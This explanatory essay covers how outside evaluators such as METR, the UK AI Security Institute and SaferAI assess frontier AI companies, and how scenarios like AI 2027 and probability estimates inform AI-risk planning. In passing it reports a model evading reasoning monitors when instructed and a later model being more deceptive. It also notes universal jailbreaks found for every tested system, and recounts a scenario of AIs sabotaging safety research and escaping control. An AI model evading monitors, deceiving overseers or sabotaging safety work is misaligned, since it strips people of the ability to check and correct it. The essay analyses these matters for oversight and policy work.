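Anthropic has made regular self-assessment part of its safety policy. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was a practice assessment of the models the company had deployed by summer 2025. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues judged that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of misaligned actions by those models contributing substantially to a later catastrophe. In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, Anthropic committed to publishing a Risk Report on all its publicly deployed models every three to six months, with a separate analysis when a model is significantly more capable. It published the first report that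 month and the second on 14 August.

The August report also covers Model 2, which customers could not use. In the section on misalignment, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment it knows about should do little harm, and that it is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour. It expects safeguards to prevent much of the harm if some of this is wrong. It then lists limitations, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes. Outsiders can challenge any step in this argument, which is harder to do with a bare statement that a model is safe.

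*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post that shares the report's title, describes how Anthropic raised its ratings for two of four threats, though neither went above "low". The rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" to "low". The rating for known chemical and biological weapons rose after the discovery of an eleven-month gap in the company's classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous material. A test of a new model's abilities would not have found this gap, because the fault was in how the company ran its safeguards.

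When Anthropic adopted the new policy, it dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026). Semafor reports that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. A capability threshold with a pause attached commits a company in advance to pausing after a bad result. A Risk Report gives the public more information about what the company thinks the risk is, but less assurance that the company will act on it, because the company has more freedom to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

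### What METR found in the February report

METR's reviews of these reports show why companies' self-assessments need outside review. METR (2026) examined the February report's section on automated research and development. In that section, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, and inferred that the model could not fully automate AI research. It treated AI research as an early proxy for other dangerous fields, and concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low.

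Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that the tests could no longer rule much out. The first step therefore depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains why the answers were weak evidence. The lowest probability an employee could choose was "less than 50 percent". The results would have looked the same whether all 16 employees thought the chance was 40 percent or 1 percent, and a 40 percent chance is not very low. METR recommended adding an option such as "less than 1 percent", or letting people enter any number.

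Five of the 16 participants at first chose an option above the lowest. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received, but warned that employees might give more reassuring answers in a conversation than in a survey. Following up only with people who gave worrying answers can also only make the result more reassuring. Participants could read in the survey's title and introduction that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model needed a higher safety level, and METR thought this might have influenced their answers too.

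METR also found a gap in the reasoning. If an AI system carried out all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction of research, it would not have fully automated the work, but AI progress could still become dramatically faster. To get earlier warning of this, METR recommended that Anthropic report measures such as its research spending and how efficiently its algorithms use computing power.

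METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied substantially on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of science. METR would have asked for much more information if it had lacked outside evidence. Evidence from public use doesn't exist for a model that only employees use, so the self-assessment was weakest on the evidence that matters most for unreleased models.

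The review had some effect. METR expected Anthropic to correct its account of the survey, and wrote a second version on that basis. But Anthropic had a general right to veto publication, as well as a right to redact. Although Anthropic used neither, METR said it wanted future arrangements to allow only redactions.

### Comparing developers from outside

An assessor can study the industry without inside access to every company. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* pools tests of many models and plots the results by release date. For cyber skills, it sorts tasks into four levels of difficulty, from those a person without technical training could do to those that need an expert. Separate charts track the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers or to speed up AI research. Each point on a chart is one model's result, and the points together show what the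 industry as a whole can do.

Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* summarises the first edition, which drew on two years of research and appeared in December 2025. Models' success rate on the Institute's self-replication tests had risen from under 5 percent to over 60 percent in two years. The Institute did not conclude that models could replicate in the real world, where they still struggled to obtain and keep new computing resources.

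Pooling the tests also let the Institute compare safeguards. It found universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of forbidden request, for every system it tested. But some systems were far harder to break than others, mainly because their developers had put more effort into defending them. Testing the products therefore showed a difference between companies. The Institute also covered open-weight models, which are harder to protect, and found that the gap in capability between them and closed models had narrowed considerably.

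The method's main weakness is that it relies on release dates, so its charts leave out models that companies are using only internally. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who argues that a recent acceleration at Anthropic is visible only when unreleased models are included. The Institute's charts also can't show whether a company has working monitors.

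Another outside approach is to grade what companies publish. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) describes how SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored developers' safety frameworks on 65 criteria, such as whether they test with third parties. SaferAI had also scored them nine months earlier, so it could see who had improved. Meta had overtaken Google DeepMind, which replied that the scores left out some of its safety work. SaferAI didn't need anyone's permission, but it was mostly grading plans, because that is mostly what a framework contains. A company could score well for its plan to monitor agents and still use monitors that a METR researcher could disable.

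### Regulating the developer

Companies give METR access voluntarily, and a company that expects a bad result has the strongest reason to refuse. A law could require access. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose rules that would apply to the largest developers, identified by something like total research spending, rather than to particular models. Such rules could cover an unreleased model, a gap in a classifier or a badly designed monitor. Illinois's audit law of July 2026 also applies to developers.

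Bank supervision offers a precedent. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares outside evaluators working in its offices to the resident examiners that regulators place in the largest banks. But bank examiners work for the state, whereas Anthropic can choose friendlier evaluators or end their visit, which a bank can't do, unless a law or contract prevents it.

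A law with a spending threshold is designed to exempt small developers. That may be reasonable while the most dangerous abilities appear first at the richest companies. But if the cost of building a model with some dangerous ability starts at $1 billion and halves every year, it will be about $31 million after five years, which many exempt companies could easily afford. Regulating large developers can therefore give society warning of a new ability and time to prepare, but it can't contain the ability indefinitely.

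Open-weight models are a problem even when a large company makes them. Once anyone can download the weights, the developer no longer runs most of the copies, and its internal monitoring does not protect against what other people do with them. The developer may also have no relationship with the assessor. For example, METR lists evaluations of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen that it did without the companies' involvement. Such tests can measure what the models do, but they provide no information about the agents those companies use internally.

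### The price of access

Assessors working inside a company see more than they can publish. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that this is a serious problem because the science of loss-of-control risk is so young. She thinks outsiders may have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying, but shouldn't have to trust its judgement on hard scientific questions. If evaluators publish their evidence, other scientists can form their own views, companies can copy safety methods that work for a competitor, and readers can tell a careful evaluator from one that is too friendly to the company.

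Six weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) fell well short of this standard, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information was confidential and could help other AI developers go faster. That is a legitimate safety reason as well as a commercial one, and it will come up whenever an assessor studies how a company makes progress. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions and a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But as Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR admits that readers must rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

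Some readers were unwilling to do so. *Iron Makes Iron*, from Hyperdimensional, the newsletter of Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, says critics faulted the study for a lack of empirical rigour, in large part because of the redactions. Neither the critics nor METR can prove their case from the public version. A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's reasoning without publishing any secrets, which would help more than further argument over that version.

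The terms of access have been improving. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but didn't, and it made no redactions. Under terms that Anthropic announced that October, six METR researchers have company computers, office space and access to internal tools similar to that of its own risk teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or details of how the models are built. Anthropic can't veto what they publish and can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

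The acceleration study began before these arrangements, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information in it. The new terms may therefore let METR publish more next time, but they may not help much with this subject, because Anthropic still regards information about its computing power and training as commercially sensitive.

Independence also depends partly on funding. METR takes no payment for its assessments and is funded by donations, although companies have given it access and free use of their models. Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting firm, for a similar role. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that assessors should have no other significant business with the company they are assessing. Accenture may do the work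 well, but its partnership with Anthropic gives it a reason to avoid findings that would damage a client.

Replacing firms like Accenture would be difficult because so few people can do the work. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR has struggled to hire enough researchers. Each evaluator with deep access also becomes a target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key that gave access to public models. It believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

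### Between one report and the next

A regular report can be out of date soon after it appears. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) explains why the *International AI Safety Report* needed an update nine months after its first edition. In that time, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many fields, rose from about 5 percent to about 25 percent.

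Anthropic's interval of three to six months is shorter, but the blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that each report covers events only up to about a month before publication. The newest information available to the public is therefore between one and seven months old if the company publishes every six months, and between one and four months old if it publishes every three. At the recent rate of about one new leading model every seven weeks, three or four could come out during a six-month interval.

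Outside review adds a further delay, as the dates of the first two reports show.

| | February report | August report |
|---|---|---|
| Most capable model covered | Claude Opus 4.6 | Model 2, as of 15 July |
| Outside review published | 8 May, by METR | 20 October and 5 November, by METR |
| Newer Anthropic models by then | Mythos Preview | Opus 5, Opus 5.5, Model 3 and Model 4 |

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out in November, 16 weeks after the date Anthropic's August report describes. METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. A warning threshold is much less useful if outsiders can dispute the company's reading of it only after two more models have finished training.

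Anthropic's promise of a separate analysis for a significantly more capable model should help, since the analysis would not have to wait for a scheduled date. It works only if the company recognises such a model promptly. Evaluators who stay inside the company could check that judgement when the company makes it, provided they can raise an alarm before their next scheduled report.

Findings about safeguards also go out of date. In the spring, METR was reassured that models had to reason in text that monitors could read. By September, OpenAI had found that Astra could evade such monitors when told to. METR had expected the situation to get worse, saying in May that more robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible within months. An assessor could go further and give each reassuring finding an expiry date, or name in advance the discovery that would invalidate it.

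## Whether detailed scenarios help or mislead

Even the best assessment of a company describes what its models can do now, and it will be out of date before many preparations are finished. People who want to prepare in time have to imagine what could happen next, and one way to do that is to write a scenario, a connected story of how events could unfold. Some analysts fill their scenarios with dates, quantities and decisions, while others think so much detail makes a guess look like knowledge.

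### One future, month by month

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, released *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, April 2025). The scenario's lead writer, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. It follows an invented American company called OpenBrain. By early 2026, AI agents help OpenBrain improve its algorithms 50 percent faster than its staff could alone. In early 2027, China steals the weights of OpenBrain's best model, making the race between the two countries closer and more intense. AI takes over more and more of AI research, and within about a year it is much better than the best humans at every intellectual task.

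OpenBrain's models acquire goals that nobody intended, and its staff see signs that the models are sabotaging safety research. Someone leaks the evidence to the *New York Times*, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the company keeps racing, and by 2030 AI systems run nearly everything and kill almost all humans with a biological weapon. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and switches to a safer way of building AI, which works.

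The team wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw it away and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act as governments and companies, and on comments from more than 100 people. They also published separate forecasts of computing power, AI goals and other inputs.

The scenario's writers did not think the whole story was likely. Eli Lifland, one of them, told Filan (2026) in *50*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, that the team chose what they considered the likeliest answer to the main questions, then filled in details they knew to be individually unlikely. He recalled giving a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 percent to the particular goals that the AIs acquire in the story. The team considered 2027 the single most likely year for superhuman AI to arrive, but their median estimates were later.

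Choosing the most likely event at every point also makes a scenario unrealistic, because it leaves out surprises. Lifland gave the example of a very strange event with a 3 percent chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the most likely option will never include it, yet the chance that it happens at least once in three years is 1 − 0.97^36, or about 67 percent. Lifland thinks the team probably included too few surprises, but any particular one would also have been easy for critics to attack.

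### What the detail is for

Writing out the details can expose an assumption that a summary would hide. Lifland and his co-writers tried to write an ending in which humanity gets much longer than two or three months to solve alignment, but they couldn't find a believable political route to it. In the hopeful ending they published, people are never very confident that their alignment methods will work. Someone who writes only "and then governments slow down AI development" wouldn't notice the difficulty. Still, a few writers' failure to imagine a route is weak evidence that none exists. In September 2026 the head of Anthropic called for a voluntary global slowdown, and The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, though President Trump did not.

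A detailed story also gives critics specific claims to dispute. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) says the scenario is far off and offers rival predictions, including that nothing particularly scary will happen by the end of 2027 and that AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself. Readers will be able to check both sets of predictions against events.

Scenarios are also useful for rehearsal. *AI 2027* compares the exercise to the American military's war games about Taiwan, which are worthwhile even though nobody can predict how such a war would go. An official who has to decide during a game whether to shut down a model may discover that nobody has the authority to do it.

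The team also wanted to persuade people. Lifland told Filan that the danger feels more real in a scenario than in an abstract argument, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* ("The end is coming later, AI won't destroy the world soon") reports that Vice President JD Vance appeared to refer to the scenario in an interview, while the neuroscientist Gary Marcus called it "a work of fiction". Kokotajlo told Jasmine Sun that most fiction is written to entertain or to prove a point, while his team was trying to guess what would happen.

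### Checking the story against events

The AI Futures Project has graded its own predictions by estimating how fast events are moving compared with its scenario. A pace of 100 percent would mean that events are moving exactly as fast as the scenario predicted.

| Comparison | What the team compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Numerical predictions for 2025 | About 65 percent of the predicted pace |
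| August 2026 | An updated set of numerical predictions | 70 to 90 percent, with 75 percent as a working figure |
| November 2026 | How much AI is speeding up AI progress at Anthropic | Five months ahead of the story |

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's February comparison, reports that the best score by the middle of 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, was 74.5 percent, below the predicted 85 percent. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. In the story, OpenBrain's rivals are three to nine months behind, but the team thought the real gap between the top American companies was two months at most.

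Most of the qualitative predictions were on pace. For example, AI agents became useful but unreliable, and coding agents spread quickly. Some of these predictions were easy, and the team admits that its description of how companies train models was already true when the story came out.

The 65 percent figure depends heavily on the team's decision to group the predictions into categories and give each category equal weight. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead gives 75 percent, and their median is 84 percent, largely because seven of them concern computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. The team had a sensible reason for not letting computing power dominate, but it was choosing how to grade its own work.

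*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimate to between 70 and 90 percent, but the rise may not mean that progress sped up, because the AI Futures Project had dropped some older predictions from the calculation. The update called the section on the middle of 2026 "more of a miss", because the Chinese government had apparently not merged the country's AI projects as it does in the story. The largest numerical error was in public opinion, where the team's chosen survey showed no growth in concern about AI. Both misses are about how people respond to AI. Malcolm Murray, an AI risk expert quoted by Antena 3, had argued that the real world's enormous inertia would delay social change.

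In November, METR published its study of Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level that the story reaches five months later. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by then. They brought their timelines forward as a result.

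This comparison covers one quantity at one company. METR would not have been surprised by a true overall speed-up of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and at the low end the company might no longer be ahead of the story. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but acknowledging that the company's redactions make them harder to check.

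The result is still a good example of how detail can help. Many people had predicted that AI would speed up AI research. Because Kokotajlo and his co-writers put numbers and dates on that prediction, they could tell that the speedup, which drives the rest of their scenario, was ahead of their forecast.

The grades are much weaker evidence about whether the story will end as *AI 2027* describes. A reader commenting on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* noted that people can grade benchmark scores and revenue, but can't grade a claim that a model is aligned until something goes badly wrong. GPT-6.1 Astra's deceptive behaviour fits the early part of the story, but it also fits many stories that end well. The scenario's writers warned that their forecasts for the years after 2026 were much less grounded.

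### Why a fuller story can seem likelier

Suppose a scenario has six steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all six happen is 0.8^6, or about 26 percent. Every added detail that isn't certain lowers the probability, even a plausible one. Twenty details that are each 95 percent likely, given the ones before, have only about a 36 percent chance of all being right.

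People often judge a more detailed description to be more probable than a simpler one. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an imaginary woman called Linda, who is outspoken and very bright and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. They asked 142 students which was more probable: that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. About 85 percent chose the second. But every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller, so the second can't be more probable than the first. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

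Experts can also judge a detailed scenario more probable than a broader event that includes it. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 professional analysts at a forecasting conference. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for the invasion and suspension together. The second estimate was more than three times the first, even though both events together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone.

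The invasion gives the analysts a reason for the suspension, which makes the suspension easier to imagine. Readers of *AI 2027* may respond the same way. "AI kills almost everyone by 2030" sounds far-fetched to many people, but it may seem more believable after they read about a theft, an arms race, a leaked memo and a committee vote. Lifland's observation that a story feels more real than an argument could describe the same effect.

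However, the experiment doesn't show that the higher estimate is wrong. The analysts who considered only the suspension may have put its probability too low because they couldn't think of anything that would cause it. A story can correct that failure of imagination. The mistake is to give the story a higher probability than the outcome it ends with. A forecaster can avoid this by estimating both and making sure the story's probability is lower. Tversky and Kahneman also found that people made the mistake less often when asked how many out of 100 people fit each description, instead of what percentage.

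The 26 percent in the example is the probability of one exact story, and the same outcome could happen in other ways. Critics sometimes treat an implausible detail in *AI 2027* as a reason to dismiss the danger. Lifland answers that once misaligned AIs are running everything, the outcome is "overdetermined", and the biological weapon is only one way it could happen.

### How splitting up an event can mislead

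A forecaster can also make almost any event look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example is an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages Donald Trump had to get through to become the Republican nominee. At 50 percent each, the chance of getting through all six is about 2 percent, but Trump won the nomination.

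The method behind the 2 percent estimate has a flaw, although one surprising result doesn't prove the estimate wrong. A candidate who has survived three stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so his chance at the fourth should be higher. If the six chances were 50, 60, 70, 80, 85 and 90 percent, the combined chance would be about 13 percent. Yudkowsky argues that people find it hard to imagine how much they would change their minds if the earlier steps really happened.

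He also thinks people are reluctant to call any step nearly certain. If ten steps are each 99 percent likely, the chance of all ten is about 90 percent. A forecaster who says 90 percent for each because it sounds more modest will end up with 35 percent.

Considering only one route to a catastrophe can also lead analysts to underestimate the risk. Kaj Sotala's *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018) lists several ways an AI system could get each thing it would need to cause a catastrophe. For example, a system could escape its developer's control, its owner could release it for profit, or criminals could steal it. It could become powerful through a sudden jump in ability or because people gradually handed over control. Showing that a sudden jump is impossible would rule out only some of the combinations.

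If there are five independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 10 percent chance of occurring, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41 percent. As with the twenty AI systems described earlier, a shared cause can lower this total, which is only 10 percent if the five routes always occur together or not at all. Listing steps can hide a danger, but listing routes can exaggerate it, because a pessimist could imagine twenty independent routes at 10 percent each and arrive at 88 percent.

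The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is a good test of these criticisms. He divided one kind of AI catastrophe into six steps and estimated the chance of each, assuming all the earlier ones happened.

| Step | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| By 2070, it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems with advanced abilities that can plan and act strategically | 65 percent |
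| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80 percent |
| It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than systems that do but still look attractive to use | 40 percent |
| Some systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65 percent |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40 percent |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95 percent |

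The product is about 5 percent. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

His method avoids some of the problem because he made each estimate conditional on the earlier steps, and the steps are broad enough to include many different stories, including ones where nobody steals OpenBrain's weights and no committee votes the wrong way. But the answer is very sensitive to the inputs. A reasonable person could raise the six estimates to 75, 90, 60, 80, 60 and 98 percent and get about 19 percent, or lower them to 55, 70, 20, 50, 20 and 92 percent and get about 0.7 percent.

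The fifth step also shows how hard conditional estimates are to make. To judge it, a forecaster has to imagine a world in which AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power. The damage might frighten governments into shutting such systems down, which would make the fifth step less likely. But it would also be evidence that people are bad at controlling these systems, and that is a reason to think the step more likely.

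Carlsmith's 5 percent leaves out existential risk from deliberate misuse of AI and from slow social decline in which no AI system seeks power. The calculation is most useful for locating disagreements. Two people who reach 1 percent and 20 percent can compare their six numbers and may find that they disagree mainly about how hard it is to build a system that doesn't seek power.

### Predicting the end but not the route

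Yudkowsky and Nate Soares try to avoid this arithmetic. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone on Earth will die, but they don't claim to know when or how. They compare their prediction to saying that an ice cube will melt in hot water, which doesn't require knowing where each molecule will go. Similarly, a beginner who plays the best chess program will lose, though nobody can say which moves will decide the game.

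Yudkowsky and Soares give general reasons for their view. Developers grow AI models through training instead of designing each part, so they can't precisely choose a model's goals. A superintelligent system with even slightly different goals from ours would have uses for the resources we need to live, and we wouldn't be able to stop it from taking them. The book includes a detailed story about one such system, but only as an illustration, so showing that one scene is implausible doesn't refute their argument.

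The analogies to the ice cube and the chess program show that we can sometimes predict an outcome without knowing the steps that lead to it, but they don't show that we can do this for superintelligence. We can be confident that the ice cube will melt because people have watched ice melt countless times, and that the chess program will win because it has a long record of beating people, but nobody has observed a superintelligence.

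Leaving out the route and the date also removes most of the ways to check the claim. The prediction begins with "if anyone builds it", so no event can contradict it until someone does. If it is right, nobody will survive to learn from the result. A forecast of a particular sequence of events could be checked sooner, against the early events in the sequence.

Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that their premises are testable now. Researchers can study whether training gives models goals that developers didn't intend, and whether methods for correcting this keep working as models become more capable. The evidence from OpenAI is mixed. Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor in alignment tests, but the next version was more deceptive. But someone who accepts their argument can accept either result, because the argument is about far more capable systems. To make the premises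 properly testable, supporters would have to say in advance which results in existing models would make them less confident.

Lifland's claim that the outcome is overdetermined has the same weakness. *AI 2027* makes many predictions about revenue, computing power and test scores, and deserves credit for doing so. But its most important claim, that misaligned AI in charge of everything would kill nearly everyone, depends on a general argument that those predictions don't test.

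### Planning without probabilities

Planners don't always need to know which scenario is most likely. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the research organisation RAND set out a method called robust decision making. An analyst uses a computer to test a proposed plan in hundreds or thousands of different futures, looks for what the bad results have in common, then changes the plan and tests it again. The aim is a plan that does reasonably well in most futures, even if it isn't the best for any of them.

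RAND researchers used the method with a Southern California water agency worried about climate change. They found that the agency's plan did badly mainly when three things happened together: rainfall dropped sharply, climate change reduced imported water more than expected, and less rain soaked into the ground. The agency could then watch for those conditions and prepare extra measures without first agreeing on how likely the conditions were.

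An invented example shows how this could work for AI. The numbers are total losses, including the cost of the measure itself.

| Measure | AI escapes human control | Someone uses AI to make a pathogen | AI progress stalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A long pause in AI development | 30 | 35 | 30 |
| Better security at AI companies, DNA screening and clean indoor air | 45 | 25 | 8 |
| No new measures | 90 | 60 | 0 |

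One common rule is to choose the measure with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the gap between a measure's loss and the smallest loss available in the same future. The maximum regret is 60 for doing nothing and 15 for the package of protections. It is 30 for the pause, because the pause does unnecessary harm if progress stalls anyway. A planner could therefore choose the package without deciding which future is most likely.

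In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi applies similar reasoning to dates. He warns against plans that need more time than a rapid takeoff in 2027 would allow, and against plans that assume the crucial events will happen in 2027 and have no fallback if they don't. Avoiding both mistakes is a better standard for a plan than fitting one scenario closely.

A detailed scenario can supply one of the futures in such an exercise, but the planner also needs others that differ from it in important ways. The two endings of *AI 2027* aren't enough, because they share the same companies, theft and rapid progress until late in the story. A measure could work in both endings and still fail if the most dangerous model came from a small company, or if anyone could download it.

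This approach works best for measures that are cheap, reversible and useful in many futures. Better protection for model weights makes sense whether the thief is a criminal or a government, and clean air helps against natural diseases as well as engineered ones. Planners can agree on such measures even if they disagree about superintelligence.

It works less well when the measures are expensive and the futures call for opposite choices. If the package in the example were much less effective against an AI that had escaped control, so that the loss was 80 instead of 45, its largest regret would be 50 and the pause would become the better choice. The planner would have to know how well the package works against a superhuman AI, which nobody has been able to test.

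Choosing which futures to include also reintroduces judgments about probability. Almost nobody plans for an alien invasion, because it seems too unlikely. If an analyst includes a future just because it is terrible, a rule based on the largest regret may let that future determine the whole plan, however improbable it is.

For a high-stakes decision, it may be enough to know whether the probability is above or below a certain threshold. Suppose a pause loses 5 units of value in every future and would certainly prevent a loss of 100 units if AI would otherwise escape control. The pause is then worthwhile if the chance of that larger loss is above 5 percent. Carlsmith's original estimate is almost exactly 5 percent, and modest changes to his six numbers move it well above or below that threshold.

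## What predicted dates are worth

A planner who decides that a danger justifies some preparation still has to estimate how much time there is. A company can patch its monitoring software in a week, but redesigning its data centres might take three years, which is too late if dangerous models arrive first. Forecasters supply dates for decisions like this, but the dates change a lot. In November 2026, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved one of his dates about three years earlier within a week of METR's report on Anthropic.

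### What a timeline states

A useful timeline names an event, defines it, assigns probabilities to the years in which it could happen, and states any conditions. In their November forecast, Lifland and colleagues think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows AI development substantially. They define its arrival as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.

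The condition matters because the same forecasters are calling for a pause. If governments or companies listen to them and 2027 passes without such a system, the forecast won't have been wrong. But a critic could fairly ask them to specify in advance how much of a slowdown would count, since otherwise they could use almost any delay to excuse a missed date.

People also use "timeline" for the time until very different events. Zvi's list includes when AI takes over AI research, when human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and when everyone is dead. Someone who expects the first in 2028 might expect the last much later or never.

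Forecasters often give only the median, the year by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. Ord's *Broad Timelines* shows how much this leaves out, using a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead writer of *AI 2027*, for AI that can match or beat the best human experts at almost any intellectual task. Kokotajlo's median is 2030. His most likely single year is 2028, but he gives only a 27 percent chance that such AI will exist by then, and a 10 percent chance that it will take more than about 25 years.

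Ord divides the same forecast by American presidential terms. The chance is 28 percent for the current term, 35 percent for the next, 13 percent for the one after that, and 24 percent for all later terms. An official who planned only for the most likely term would ignore almost two thirds of the probability.

Two people with the same forecast can even sound as if they disagree. One warns that AI could transform the world within three years, and the other replies that it will more likely take ten or twenty. Ord, who believes both, forecasts when AI will be able to take over the world if misaligned and will be doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date is 2038, and he gives an 80 percent chance that such AI arrives between 3 and 100 years from now.

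Ord gives such a wide spread mainly because well-informed people disagree, and nobody should be confident that the others are all mistaken. A wide spread is a good default for an outsider. The argument is weaker for someone who has seen strong evidence that the others haven't, as a few people inside AI companies may have.

### The record of past predictions

People have been predicting human-level AI since the early days of computing. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* reports that in 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky expected that machines would soon be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics.

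*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint if the predictor had given a range. Predictions were often fifty years apart. Of the 95 predictors, 34 expected human-level AI 16 to 25 years after making the prediction, and the 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern.

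A cynical explanation for the twenty-year predictions is that twenty years is soon enough to make the predictor's work seem important, but far enough away that he or she is unlikely to be embarrassed by being wrong. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. It failed, because only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

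Armstrong and Sotala's best-known conclusion, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, was a mistake. Grace (2016) noticed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the database they used didn't record who was an expert. They had apparently misread a column about how each person reached a prediction, where one possible entry was "expert authority". As a result, the futurist Ray Kurzweil counted as an expert in some rows and a non-expert in others. Armstrong and Sotala both agreed that this was an error.

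Armstrong then compared groups that did reflect people's occupations. Researchers in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can, put its arrival 10 to 25 years ahead in 54 percent of their predictions. The figure was 27 percent for other AI researchers and 13 percent for people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists. Predictions therefore differed by occupation, though the comparison can't show which group is right. The database also includes only people who chose to make a prediction, and they may have been more excited about AI than colleagues who didn't.

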